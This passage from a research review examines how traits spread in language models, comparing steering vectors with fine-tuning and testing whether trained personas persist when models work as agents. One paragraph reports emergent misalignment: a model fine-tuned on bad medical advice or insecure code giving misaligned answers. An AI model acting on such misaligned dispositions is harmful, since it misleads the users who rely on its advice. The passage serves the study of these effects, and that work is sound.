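which generally differs from one input x to another. When Adila and colleagues trained additions that could vary with the input and applied them to the whole output of a layer, average accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues also steered at the output of a layer, so the location is unlikely to be the main problem. Their addition had a fixed size and direction.

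This matters for spread because a fixed addition gives medical and DIY questions the same push, so a difference in the results can only come from how the model responds to it. Fine-tuning can also push medical questions further than DIY questions, and the size of this gap may depend on the layer. In the threshold model above, training different layers could change c, but steering has no equivalent way to change it.

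A direction may therefore approximate a trait's strength well but its spread between subjects poorly. Trait adapters kept most of their effect when researchers replaced them with a fixed addition, but that test measured the traits' strength, not their spread. The finding also complicates the choice of a layer for computing cosines. Chen and colleagues choose the layer where steering changes a trait most, which is sensible for controlling the trait, but the geometry of another layer may better predict what training will do.

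Misalignment directions from different training data can be even worse substitutes for each other. Li and colleagues trained OLMo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice, after which 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code instead raised it to 15.3%.

### Character that fades outside chat

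Changing the subject is a mild test of spread, because the user is still asking for advice, as in training. Models also work as agents, calling tools over many steps to complete a task, and developers who deliberately train a character usually want it to persist in this work too.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained three small open models to adopt each of 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic and loving. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements of its character. A larger model answered prompts while following these statements, and they trained the small model to favour those answers over its own. They then trained it on 12,000 texts it had generated in character, including reflections on itself and conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues found that the resulting characters were harder to break than those produced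 by system prompts or steering.

It is less clear how deeply such training changes a model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on a character can produce fluent role-play with little change in what the model internally represents as true. Emergent misalignment changed that representation broadly, and open character training had an intermediate effect. Models that behave similarly in chat can therefore have differences that show up in other settings.

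In May 2026, researchers tested ten of the released personas in an agentic task. Each model received a long system prompt with a list of tools, worked through several steps with simulated results, and finished by sending an email. A classifier that Maiya and colleagues had trained on chat replies predicted which persona had written the email. Its score, macro-F1, combines the share of a persona's texts it identifies with the share of its predictions of that persona that are correct, averaged over personas. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.09.

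| Text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Chat replies, fully trained models | 0.86–0.94 |
| Emails, fully trained models | 0.29–0.55 |
| Emails, models with only the first stage of training | 0.18–0.26 |

The character weakened considerably in the agentic task but did not disappear, and the second stage of training still helped. Some personas weakened much more than others.

Writing an email may itself suppress a persona, whether or not the model is acting as an agent. A sarcastic assistant might reasonably drop the sarcasm when it writes to someone on a user's behalf. The classifier was also trained on chat replies, so it might miss a persona that a human reader would recognise in an email. To test these explanations, the researchers removed the agentic parts of the prompt and asked the models only to draft the email. They found that most of the loss came from the agentic setting and a smaller part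 from the email format. The classifier read emails in both cases, so its unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the larger part.

These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiment used one type of task, so larger agents may keep their character better. A line fitted between two chat subjects would not have predicted the loss of character, because it describes how a behaviour spreads from one kind of question to another within the same format. Calibrating such a line for agents would require rates from agentic tasks. Comparing context vectors might give some warning before anyone runs the task, because the comparison could include the tool list and the long system prompt.
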